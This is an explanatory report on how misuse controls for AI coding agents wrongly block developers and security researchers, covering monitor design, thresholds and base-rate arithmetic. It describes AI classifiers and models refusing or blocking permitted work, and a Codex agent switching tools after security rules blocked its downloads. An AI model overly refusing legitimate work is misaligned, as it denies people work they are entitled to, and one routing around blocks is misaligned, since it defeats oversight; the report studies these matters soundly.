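# False positives of loop-level misuse controls on legitimate developers and security researchers

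## Loop-level controls and the two errors they can make

An AI coding agent is a language model that can open and edit files, run commands and read the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Providers run misuse controls, which are automated safeguards that try to keep people from using an agent to break into computer systems, write ransomware or do similar harm. These controls make two kinds of error. They let some attackers through, and they stop some developers and security researchers who are doing nothing wrong. Most published evidence on the problem concerns cybersecurity, and most of it concerns controls that judge a single request, a single reply or an account's record. Controls that follow an agent's work from one run of the code to the next are rarer, and providers have published much less about them.

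### The execution feedback loop

The execution feedback loop is the cycle in which an agent runs code, reads the result and revises the code. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a parser, here a small program that reads the dates in a text file. The agent writes it and runs the developer's tests. One test fails, and the error message shows 25 in the month field. The agent works out that the file puts the day first, swaps two lines and runs the tests again. A different test fails on a blank line, the agent fixes that too, and the third run passes. A session is one continuous run of work between a user and an agent, including all its messages, commands and outputs.

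Much of an agent's practical value comes from working in a loop. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that most evaluations still score a model's first attempt, while the real-world value of code repair comes mostly from iteration.

The same holds for someone attacking a system. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never allowed. A first draft may well work only in part. For example, it might crash the target without taking it over, or work on one version of the software and fail on the next. An expert can read the crash and see what to change, but a non-expert is stuck unless an agent reads the crash and tries again. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released in September 2026. The company hypothesises that an attacker would need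 repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about one harmful answer slipping past one layer of defence. The document's cyber section lists repeated attempts and fragmented workflows among the threats, and describes a user who combines individually permissible steps into a harmful whole, but it does not include a similar hypothesis.

So a provider has a reason to interrupt the loop even when no single step looks bad, but the parser went through the same cycle.

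### What a control can judge

A loop-level control is a safeguard that evaluates or interrupts a sequence of executions rather than a single request. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) divides any such monitor into three parts: a view (the part of the record it receives), a cadence (the messages at which it makes a judgment) and a scoring function that converts the view into a suspicion score. The operator sets a threshold, the score at which the control acts. A monitor that receives only the current message cannot detect that the same file is being revised for the ninth time.

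The narrowest unit of control is the request. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes safeguards that detect and block requests. When a user types one sentence to an agent, the agent software may send the model a new request after every run of the code. A classifier that checks thirty such requests makes thirty separate decisions, and it becomes a control on the loop only if information from one decision carries over to the next.

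An exchange is a request and the model's reply. OpenAI's misuse monitor for Astra works at roughly this level. A fast classifier picks out messages on cyber or biological topics. A slower reasoning model then classifies the generated response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. The monitor scans the messages in every conversation, but OpenAI describes it as judging a particular response.

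Judging a whole session means reading its steps together. OpenAI has deployed a similar control with Astra, but to detect misalignment rather than misuse. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions alongside the conversation, and can pause or end the conversation. It is designed to detect agents that exceed their user's instructions, for instance by deleting data unasked. The misuse monitor covers malicious users whose agents do exactly as told. In this deployment, session-level control is limited when a customer's software sends stateless requests, which have no lasting conversation identifier. The system can still check each request, but cannot join them into a trajectory or pause anything automatically.

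The next unit wider than a session is the account. OpenAI combines various signals from an account's behaviour and can escalate an account that passes a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a person. The widest unit covers several accounts at once, to catch attackers who split a job between them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) used simulated traffic to test a monitor that clusters earlier conversations and reads the relevant clusters alongside the current one.

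A control can affect more than the activity it flags. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the rules for customers who reach its models through the programming interface, an entire organisation can lose access when suspicious activity exceeds a threshold, if the organisation has not given each end user a separate identifier. This includes colleagues whose work no classifier flagged. A blocked request can also affect the rest of a session, though this is milder. The security researcher Graham Helton asked Claude Code about configuration options for git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves a version of the code). According to the refusal reproduced in Helton (2026), *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, he had to edit his last message or start a new session, and a new session means leaving behind the context of the old one.

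OpenAI's documents together describe five ways a provider can respond to a flag: warning the user, fallback (sending the request to a less capable model), blocking the reply, pausing, and limiting the account. As an example of fallback, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2.

### What could count as a signal

The crudest loop-level control counts failed runs and acts after a set number in a row. Engineers already build counters of this type to stop stuck agents from wasting time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose loop can end after three consecutive failed attempts at recovery. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the documentation of another agent, describes a guard that adds a note when the model makes the same call with the same arguments three times in a row, and ends the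 turn at the twentieth. It ignores results, so a repeated success counts the same as a repeated failure. These guards also misfire on honest work. A reply to *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, says that loop detection can trigger wrongly during long tasks with many changes.

The failure counter does not seem to be publicly documented as a misuse control. Neither OpenAI's Astra system card and API rules nor Anthropic's descriptions of its cyber safeguards and of Claude Code describe a control that acts on failing runs alone. A provider could still use one without disclosing it. OpenAI, for example, keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards, withholds details that could help attackers, and says that its enforcement thresholds vary by product and change over time. But providers have an obvious reason not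 to want such a counter, since the parser would have triggered it.

The closest deployed session-level counter is in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier approves or denies the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and brings in the human after three consecutive denials or twenty in total, and the process terminates if no human is present. Auto mode is now the default on several of Anthropic's plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*), so the counter is in wide use. But it counts only blocked actions, so a test that fails forty times adds nothing to the total. The classifier couldn't count failures anyway, because Anthropic strips command outputs from its input. Its target also differs from that of a misuse control, because Anthropic tuned it to catch an overeager agent that goes beyond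 what the user approved.

Successive edits to the same payload, the part of an attack that does the damage once the attacker is in, would be a more specific signal. A control using this signal would have to recognise that one version of a file refines the previous one and that both look malicious. No provider document named here describes it as a separate signal. OpenAI comes closest with its account-level enforcement, where repeated attempts at exploit chaining (joining several flaws into one attack) can count towards enforcement when they suggest malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. The description does not mention whether the attempts worked.

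Researchers disagree on how much weight to give repetition. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of monitors that watch agents for unauthorised behaviour, tells its monitor not to treat repeated attempts as independent evidence of intent.

The third signal is a suspicion score that accumulates. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for catching attempts to talk a model out of its safety training over several turns, shows how this works. A model assigns each turn a risk $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The system converts the risk to log-odds, $\Lambda_t = \ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}$, subtracts $\kappa$, the average log-odds in benign conversations, and adds the remainder to a running total that cannot drop below zero:

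$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa)$$

The alarm goes off when $G_t$ reaches a threshold $A$. For example, suppose that $\kappa = -3$, $A = 6$, and the risk is 0.2 at every turn (these values are invented). The log-odds of 0.2 are about −1.4, so each turn adds about 1.6 and the total passes 6 on the fourth turn. The method is meant to catch a patient attacker who keeps every step mild, but it also sets off the alarm for a developer who spends four turns fixing a network scanner at a risk of 0.2 per turn.

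Designers must then decide how long the score should persist. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a 2026 study of ordinary security alerting rather than AI misuse, varied the half-life of accumulated risk. When the half-life increased from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day and the share of attacks among the top-ranked alerts fell. With the longer half-life, scores accumulated harmless noise faster than evidence of attacks. No one has shown whether this result would hold for coding sessions, though a developer's week also contains a lot of harmless noise.

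Published tests cover scores that accumulate over a conversation. OpenAI's account thresholds may work similarly, but the company does not publish the formula. Neither company's documents describe a deployed misuse control that adds up suspicion over successive code runs in one session.

### False positives and missed attacks

Whatever signal and unit a control uses, it either flags a case or does not, and the case either is or is not misuse. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 sessions.

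| | Misuse | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 (caught attacks) | 45 (false positives) |
| **Not flagged** | 20 (missed attacks) | 855 (correctly left alone) |

A false positive is legitimate work that the control flags as misuse. A missed attack, or false negative, is misuse that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the control flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attacks that it flags, here 80 of 100. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are misuse. It is 10% in the table, far higher than a provider should expect. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world and common in benchmarks. If misuse were rarer than in the table, the same 5% false-positive rate would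 mean that a much larger share of the flags fell on innocent people.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing what each one counts. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls (single commands or other actions by the agent) from its own employees and reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, compared with a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases of overreach. If errors were independent, a session of 200 such actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful denial. Anthropic designed auto mode with this in mind, so after a single denial the agent needs only one retry. With the same classifier, a control that ended the session at the first flag would interrupt more than half of such sessions.

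Published results also sometimes report detections and false positives in different units. The cross-account monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* caught 81.1 to 87.2% of attack campaigns while flagging 2.35 to 3.09% of benign conversations. A campaign spans many conversations, which gives the monitor many chances to catch it. At those rates, an ordinary user with a hundred conversations a month should also expect two or three flags.

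All of this assumes that someone can sort the cases into the two columns. The date parser is easy to sort. When an agent runs an exploit against a server, the correct column depends on whether the server's owner agreed to the test, and the session may not show that agreement.

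## Why debugging and authorised security testing look like misuse

A penetration test is an attempt to break into a computer system with the owner's consent. The tester scans for open services, tries weak passwords, runs exploits and, once inside, looks for a route to more valuable machines. A criminal does much the same things in much the same order. Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity expert quoted by the policy institute CEPA, says that the first steps of exploiting a network and of defending it look identical. The test is legitimate because of an agreement, typically a document that names the systems and the dates and usually sits in someone's email. The agent has only the code, the commands and their output. Even if the tester pasted the agreement into the session, a control could not verify the signature.

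A developer debugging a login page faces a milder form of the same difficulty. The agent sends the server one malformed password after another, reads each response and adjusts the next attempt. This is testing if the server belongs to the developer, but the session may not establish who owns it.

A user can say they have permission, but so can an attacker, and a control that accepted the claim would soon be useless. With some models, the claim even makes refusal more likely. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues used 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend networks, to study how often models refuse authorised defensive tasks whose wording resembles an attack. In a post on the research, Scale Labs reports that mentioning authorisation amplified the effect of attack-like words. These results concern a model's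 own refusals, not a separate classifier or a control on the loop, but they suggest that a bare claim of permission doesn't settle whether the work is authorised.

### The behavioural twin

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, give a precise form to a closely related problem. They want to find AI agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages, but so does an ordinary installer that downloads packages and runs their setup scripts. They describe a running program $p$ by a pair:

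$$x(p) = (\beta(p),\ \iota(p))$$

Here $\beta(p)$ is the behaviour of program $p$, such as which processes start which others and when connections open, and $\iota(p)$ is its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs $a$ and $b$ are behavioural twins if $\beta(a) = \beta(b)$ and $\iota(a) \neq \iota(b)$. A detector $f$ that depends only on $\beta$ must give $f(a) = f(b)$, so it flags both programs or neither. In their example, both programs run the same script with the same shell and connection pattern, but only one contacts a language model.

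Canale and Soulis tested this on 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads, repeating the test five times on one workstation. Two simple rules about processes and connections flagged every benign twin. Their own detector, which also looks up the identity of the remote service, flagged no benign twins and detected every agent in most runs. They say the benchmark is too small to rank detectors.

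The same argument applies by analogy to misuse, with authorisation in place of identity. Suppose one user runs an exploit against a server whose owner agreed to the test, and another runs the same exploit against a server whose owner did not. If a monitor flags this behaviour with probability $q$ in both cases, its detection rate and false-positive rate both equal $q$. Precision then equals the base rate of misuse, so a flag does not help identify which user is the criminal. Moving the threshold changes $q$, but the two rates remain equal and precision stays at the base rate.

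Misuse controls face a harder problem than Canale and Soulis's detector did. The detector could recover the missing fact from the laptop itself, because Windows briefly stores the names of the services it has looked up. No comparable record exists of who is authorised to attack which server.

They also acknowledge a limit to the argument. Exact twins exist, but most real programs differ somewhere, for example in timing, and a detector that used more detailed behaviour might separate them. The same should hold for people. A tester may stop after proving that access is possible and start on a report, while a thief goes on to copy the customer database. A control that reads the whole session has a better chance of catching that difference than a classifier that judges the exploit request alone.

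### Coding agents that set off intrusion alarms

Companies use endpoint detection software to catch intruders by their behaviour. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Sophos, examines what happened when coding agents ran on Windows machines with such software. The software's rules differ from a provider's misuse controls because they apply to actions on a machine, without access to the conversation between user and agent. The analysis still shows how a legitimate agent appears to a behaviour-based detector.

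Over seven days in June 2026, rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the blocks triggered by agent activity, counted by unique machine, and rules against suspicious execution accounted for another 28.8%. Sophos also has silent rules, which log an event without blocking it. The largest categories among these were evasion, at 38.5%, and command and control (traffic an attacker uses to control a machine remotely), at 34.0%.

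A single rule, which fires when a program decrypts the logins stored in a browser, accounted for 42.6% of the credential blocks. One source of these blocks was GStack, a widely used pack of add-on skills for coding agents, whose browsing skill decrypts that data to automate a browser session. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule should fire on it.

Another case bears directly on the execution feedback loop. OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official site with certutil, a built-in Windows program that attackers also favour because it is already on the machine, and a rule blocked it. One second later it tried again with a different output path. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, then switched within three seconds to bitsadmin, another built-in tool, which a different rule blocked. Trying something else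 after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, as Sophos points out, but coding agents now do it all the time.

The percentages are shares of an unstated total number of alarms, and they leave out the machines on which agents ran without setting off any, so they are not false-positive rates. Sophos also did not establish that every alarm was false. In one case Cursor wrote a script into the Windows startup folder, a standard way for malware to survive a reboot, and the analysts could not confirm why. They add that the shift in the data is not large yet.

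Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that the company's response team had tagged as involving AI. Of these, 34 were real attacks, 25 were harmless developer tools that had triggered behavioural rules, and 27 merely contained an AI keyword. Nearly all the attacks involved fake AI software that infected its victims, and few involved an attacker's own coding agent, so the ratio of developer tools to attacks doesn't measure how often an alarm about an agent is wrong.

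Attackers with coding agents can look like developers too. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who ran around a dozen agents through a commercial coding assistant in May 2026. The agents followed the workflow of a competent software team to write malware, testing it against three vendors' security products on separate virtual machines, committing each result to version control and improving it on the next pass.

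A smaller case from *Fake AI, real malware* resembles legitimate development even more closely. An attacker used Claude as a coding agent to build a remote access trojan, a program that lets its operator control someone else's machine. The project's public description called it a tool for administering the author's own Windows computers. Over several days, the commits added and later removed a feature for opening a remote shell, encrypted the configuration, and changed the internal name from "rat-agent" to "svc". Apart from the original name, all of this might appear in the development of a real administration tool. Sophos could tell what the program was for because it turned up on the computers of a hacked financial company.

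### Anthropic's four categories

A provider that can't observe authorisation still has to decide what to block. Anthropic gives the most detailed published answer for Claude Fable 5, a model it first released in June 2026. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories by how each activity tends to divide between attack and defence.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
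|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; evading antivirus software; moving stolen data out; developing, modifying or debugging malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; bug bounties; exploit development; privilege escalation; finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that existing tools already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
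| Benign | Debugging; secure coding; system administration; malware reverse engineering; incident response; education | Allow |

Classifiers apply these categories to requests. The policy lists kinds of activity, and none of them is defined by how many times an agent has run the code.

Anthropic says that high-risk dual-use work is a normal part of a security professional's day, and that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The classifier can't establish either, so the policy blocks the whole category. Anthropic also concedes that defenders regularly evade detection tools and practise exfiltrating data, but it places both in the prohibited category because the potential harm is high and real attackers use these techniques so often.

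Some of the boundaries are hard to apply even with full knowledge of the user. Debugging is benign but debugging malware is prohibited, so work on the trojan described as an administration tool would pass as ordinary debugging if the classifier relied on that description. Reverse engineering malware (taking it apart to learn how it works) is benign, while modifying it is prohibited. An analyst who patches a sample to run in a test environment is doing both.

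Under the rule on vulnerabilities, Fable 5 should help find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not the very complex ones that normally take a top expert to find. A developer who asks for a review of her own code doesn't know in advance which kind it contains, and the classifier doesn't have that information either.

In the low-risk category, Anthropic deliberately accepts that it will block some benign work. It applies what it calls a safety margin, which lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe.

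### Which blocks count as errors

The policy divides blocked people into two groups that complaints tend to conflate. It permits the work of developers that merely resembles security work, so blocking them is a plain error by the provider's own standard. Anthropic describes blocks on benign uses as likely to be false positives. The policy forbids the work of authorised penetration testers and exploit developers, so Fable 5's classifier works as Anthropic intended when it blocks them, even though they have done nothing wrong. The same is true of Opus and Sonnet, where Anthropic blocks high-risk dual use by default alongside prohibited use. On its current help page, from October 2026, Anthropic tells customers that they may need verification if Claude blocks authorised penetration tests.

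The testers count as false positives if "legitimate" means that the system's owner agreed, but not if it means that the provider's policy allows the activity. The choice of definition can change a published error rate considerably. In the hypothetical 1,000 sessions tabulated earlier, the control flagged 80 attacks and 45 of the 900 other sessions. Suppose that 40 of those 900 were authorised penetration tests, and that they accounted for 30 of the 45 flags.

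| | Legitimate if the owner agreed | Legitimate if the policy allows it |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate per session | 45 of 900 (5.0%) | 15 of 860 (1.7%) |
| Precision | 80 of 125 (64%) | 110 of 125 (88%) |

The control is identical in both columns.

Critics of the safeguards generally use the owner's consent as the test. CSO Online's *When AI safety constrains defenders more than attackers* (2026) objects that mainstream safety models aim to prevent broad misuse and don't try to tell authorised security work from abuse. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argues more broadly, from her experience helping to renegotiate international export controls on intrusion software, that over-controlling dual-use technology weakens one's own side. As first written, those controls would have required licences for the urgent information sharing that incident response depends on. She wants to remove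 the guardrails most likely to hinder defenders while keeping others.

The critics seem right that the testers are false positives in the ordinary sense, since a person with a signed contract is not misusing anything. But it would be a mistake to measure how bad the classifier is by counting them together with the developers. Better training could in principle stop a classifier from mistaking a system audit for an intrusion, but training on session content cannot separate a tester from a criminal who does exactly the same things. Telling them apart takes information from outside the session, and CSO Online accordingly argues for checks that verify legitimate security users instead of relying on content filters alone.

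### Reports of blocked work

Public complaints show what kinds of error occur but not how often, because people choose whether to complain and the number of requests that went through without trouble is missing. SC Media, summarising a report in The Register, counts more than 30 complaints on Claude Code's GitHub page in April 2026 about blocks on apparently harmless content. Two or three a month had been normal in mid-2025, according to yurukusa's *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026). Stricter safeguards may explain the rise, but a growing number of users would also push the count up. A reader, much like the classifier, has only the user's word that the work was legitimate.

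Most of these blocks occurred on Opus models, before Anthropic published its list for Fable 5, but the list is still useful for sorting them.

**Firmware flashing.** In one of the GitHub issues that yurukusa summarises, a user was flashing circuit boards for embedded devices (loading software onto them) and setting eFuses, tiny switches in a chip that can be set only once and often lock in security keys. Terms such as "secure boot" build up in these sessions, and eventually even a simple instruction to flash the remaining boards can trigger a block. This looks like a clear error, because securing one's own hardware is defensive work.

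**System audit commands.** In another issue, an agent running an administrator's routine audit printed a 17,000-line blocklist into the session, and a block followed. System administration is on the benign list. The case also shows that a classifier that checks requests, rather than the loop itself, can still go wrong inside an execution feedback loop. Each command's output becomes part of the next request, so the classifier judges thousands of lines that the user never wrote.

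The explanation that security vocabulary builds up until it triggers the classifier is yurukusa's own. Yurukusa is an independent user who maintains free tools for the problem and sells a monthly digest about it, and can observe only which messages fail. But in *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, yurukusa says vocabulary did not cause a later wave of blocks in June 2026, because ordinary edits and even the word "hi" triggered them. The two waves may have had different causes. Either way, the resemblance to security work can't explain every wrongful block. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a post on Cursor's forum, a developer reported getting a usage-policy error for requests to change a flag from true to false or to alter a test's expected result.

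According to SC Media, the Opus 4.7 classifier flagged cybersecurity educational materials, along with standard software conversations and structural biology work. A security course has to describe attacks to teach students about them. Anthropic lists education and certifications as benign, so blocking them is another plain error, although a lab exercise that asks students to write a working exploit would count as high-risk dual use.

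In April 2026, the security researcher Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions in Claude Code and got the same error every time, PiunikaWeb reports. Exploit development is high-risk dual use, so the block followed the policy. Becker objects to the policy itself, saying that real attackers host their own models, so the restrictions mainly affect defenders. The evidence is mixed. In leaked chats, members of a ransomware group promoted an uncensored version of the open model Qwen3.5, which fits his claim. But the builder of the trojan used Claude, and the intruder with a dozen agents used a commercial assistant, so at least some attackers use services with safeguards.

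Security researchers also run into plain errors, because the kind of error depends on the task rather than the person's job. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team says the model rejected anything tangentially related to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post. Helton also works in security, but the blocked question about git hooks was one any developer might ask.

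*Regression*, a user's post about Anthropic's Managed Agents, describes a safeguard that acted within the agent's loop. According to the post, the system attached an instruction to every file the agent read, telling it to check the file for malware. The agent correctly found the code clean. It then quit because the model, rather than a classifier, misread the instruction as a ban on writing any code.

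**Incident response.** After OpenAI's test agents reportedly broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators turned to commercial models for help, but the models' guardrails blocked them. CEPA reports that the company instead investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model it ran on its own machines. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, but an investigator often has to show the model the attacker's own commands and payloads, so the request contains real attack code. In the student competition data, according to Scale Labs, models were somewhat more likely to help when a request described damage already under way, but this effect disappeared when the request included attack vocabulary. An article in CTech argues that safeguards for such work must consider the user, the environment and the authority behind the request, as well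 as dangerous commands.

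## How a threshold trades missed attacks against blocked users

A control that has no information about who authorised the work can rely only on a suspicion score, and the provider has to choose the score at which the control acts. Lowering this threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users. The number of legitimate users blocked for each attack stopped depends on how rare attacks are, how often the control checks each session, and how much attackers' behaviour differs from everyone else's. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on how much harm each missed attack and each wrongful block causes. Providers publish few of these figures, so a worked example has to use invented ones.

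### Rare attacks

Suppose a provider hosts 1,000,000 coding sessions in a month, 100 of which are attacks, and its control detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate sessions (all four figures are invented). The control then flags 90 attacks and about 1,000 legitimate sessions. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are attacks, is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%, so roughly 11 of 12 flags fall on legitimate users. If the control instead wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate sessions, it would flag about 50,000 of them, and precision would drop to about 0.2%.

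In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

When attacks are very rare, $1-\pi$ is close to 1 and $\pi D$ is tiny, so $F$ decides almost everything.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms. He imagined a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events are intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of its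 alarms would be real. Axelsson worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore such a system. When a misuse control blocks automatically, no officer reviews its alarms first, so false alarms block legitimate users.

The base rate in the example matters as much as the error rates, as the next table shows for a control with 90% detection.

| Share of sessions that are attacks | Precision at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Precision at a 5% false-positive rate |
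|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 8% | 0.2% |

Some researchers assume an attack share like the one in the top row. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's misconduct, uses 8%, an estimate from earlier studies of the share of real user queries that are malicious. It acknowledges that this is only the closest available proxy for what it measures. *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors for rogue agents, uses an attack share of 8.1% and calls it realistic. At that share, it calculates that its best monitor, with 95.4% detection and a 5.6% false-positive rate, has a precision of 60%. At an attack share of 1 in 10,000, the same monitor would have a precision of about 0.17%.

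An attack share of 8% would mean that about one coding session in twelve is an attack, which is hard to believe for a product that companies buy for their engineers. That share could be about right for a control applied only to accounts already under suspicion. The same classifier can therefore be useful for rechecking suspicious accounts but nearly useless for screening every user.

Precision also depends on what the legitimate users are doing. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied agents that follow instructions an outsider has planted in their data, which is a different problem from misuse by the user. One of their detectors reached a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, and 0.4% when 0.1% were. The first figure assumes that about a quarter of the harmless sessions were "hard negatives", which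 are easy to mistake for attacks. Without hard negatives, precision rose to 11.7%, and with only hard negatives it fell to 3.9%. For a misuse control, the hard negatives are the sessions of penetration testers and exploit developers, which is one reason exempting verified testers changes the error rates for the remaining users.

So far, detection has stayed at 90% while the false-positive rate changed. A provider cannot achieve that by moving a threshold, because both rates move together. Suppose that the suspicion scores of legitimate sessions follow a bell curve, and that attackers' scores follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations (again an invention). Of the 100 attacks and 999,900 legitimate sessions, three different thresholds would then produce these results:

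| False-positive rate per session | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Legitimate sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46 | 54 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 75 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 91 | 9 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from the 0.1% setting to the 1% setting flags about 310 more legitimate sessions for every additional attack caught. Lowering it further to the 5% setting flags about 2,500 more for every additional attack. This ratio rises because the classifier catches the obvious attackers first, and the remaining attackers have scores that many legitimate users share. Reducing missed attacks and false positives at the same time requires a classifier that better separates attackers from legitimate users.

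### Many checks in one session

These figures assume one verdict per session, but most deployed controls judge each request or exchange, and a long session can contain hundreds. Suppose that each check wrongly flags legitimate work 0.1% of the time, that a session involves 200 checks, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false flag, worked out as for auto mode earlier, is

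$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%$$

An error rate that looks negligible per check therefore interrupts almost one legitimate session in five. To reduce that to 0.1% of sessions, the provider would need a classifier that errs about once in 200,000 checks.

The attacker also has to get through 200 checks, so even if each check had only a 1% chance of flagging an attacker, 87% of attacks would trigger at least one flag. Adding checks therefore works like lowering the threshold, because it raises both detection and false positives. Axelsson called a version of this the unit of analysis problem: you have to decide how much data a detector should have examined before you can say it missed an intrusion.

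Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that works this way. At every step, it uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set, and one positive result flags the whole session. With an open model, it flagged 17% of harmless sessions on one benchmark and 22% of sessions without a successful attack on another.

The independence assumption is probably false, because errors are likely to cluster on people whose work resembles an attack. In an extreme case with the same average error of 0.1% per check, the control falsely flags 10% of checks on the 1% of users who do security work and none on the other 99%. The table shows the share of legitimate sessions that the control interrupts under two rules.

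| Rule | Errors fall at random | Errors fall on 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the first flag in a session | 18% | 1% |
| Act on the third flag in a session | 0.1% | 1% |

Under the first rule, clustering makes the control look far better because 99% of users are left alone, but the other 1% can hardly finish a session. The second rule would work very well against random errors, because three in one session are rare, but it does not help the security workers, who collect about 20 flags per session. Account-level enforcement that counts flags over weeks has the same problem. It spares a developer who was flagged once by chance but penalizes a researcher whose work the classifier misreads every day. A published average of 0.1% per check would be accurate in both columns, so it would not show whether the errors are clustered.

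Measurements from network security suggest that false positives cluster among certain kinds of users. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) built a detector for port scans, in which a remote computer tries many addresses in search of a vulnerable machine. On one laboratory's network, it wrongly flagged 33 of the 2,811 apparently harmless computers it judged. Of these, 29 were web crawlers, which routinely probe many addresses, or proxies, which pass on traffic from many users. The hard negatives in Abbasi and colleagues' data also had a much higher false-positive rate, at 38.7% per session against 11.8% for ordinary harmless sessions.

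Errors can also cluster within a session, because text that triggers a classifier once usually stays in later requests. If a blocked user tries again, the second result is therefore not independent of the first.

### Repeated failures as evidence

A control on the loop might avoid some of this by evaluating the whole sequence instead of the worst single step. The strength of a count of failed runs as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that count if the user is an attacker divided by its probability if the user is legitimate. Multiplying the prior odds of an attack by this ratio gives the odds after the observation.

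Suppose that 50% of legitimate users' runs fail and that 60% of attackers' runs do, perhaps because exploits are fiddly. (No published study seems to have measured either number.) A single failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Ten failures in a row, if independent, give

$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

If the odds of an attack were 1 to 10,000 beforehand, they are now about 1 to 1,600, so a control that blocked everyone at this point would stop roughly 1,600 legitimate users for each attacker.

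The counter is more likely to interrupt legitimate users in long sessions. A legitimate user has about a 0.1% chance of failing the first ten runs of a session, but about a 9% chance of failing ten in a row somewhere in a session of 200 runs. For attackers, the chance over 200 runs is about 38%, so the control would still miss most of them.

The calculation also makes the counter look more accurate than it is, because real failures are not independent. If the agent's machine lacks a library, every run fails for the same reason until someone installs it, so the tenth failure adds almost no new evidence. Counting all ten separately overstates the case against the developer. Attackers also may not fail more often than legitimate users. A skilled attacker with a reliable exploit might fail less often than a student learning to program, in which case a streak of failures would be evidence of innocence.

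A failed test is a weak signal because everybody produces them, but other observations can be much stronger. If attackers take some action 1,000 times as often as legitimate users, as might be true of copying a stranger's customer database, seeing it once shifts the odds as far as 38 failed tests in a row would.

### Sequential tests

A designer who doesn't trust single observations can wait for several to accumulate before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is costly because hackers are such a small share of users, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" to address this problem. Sequential tests are a more general approach, in which the length of the wait depends on the evidence gathered so far.

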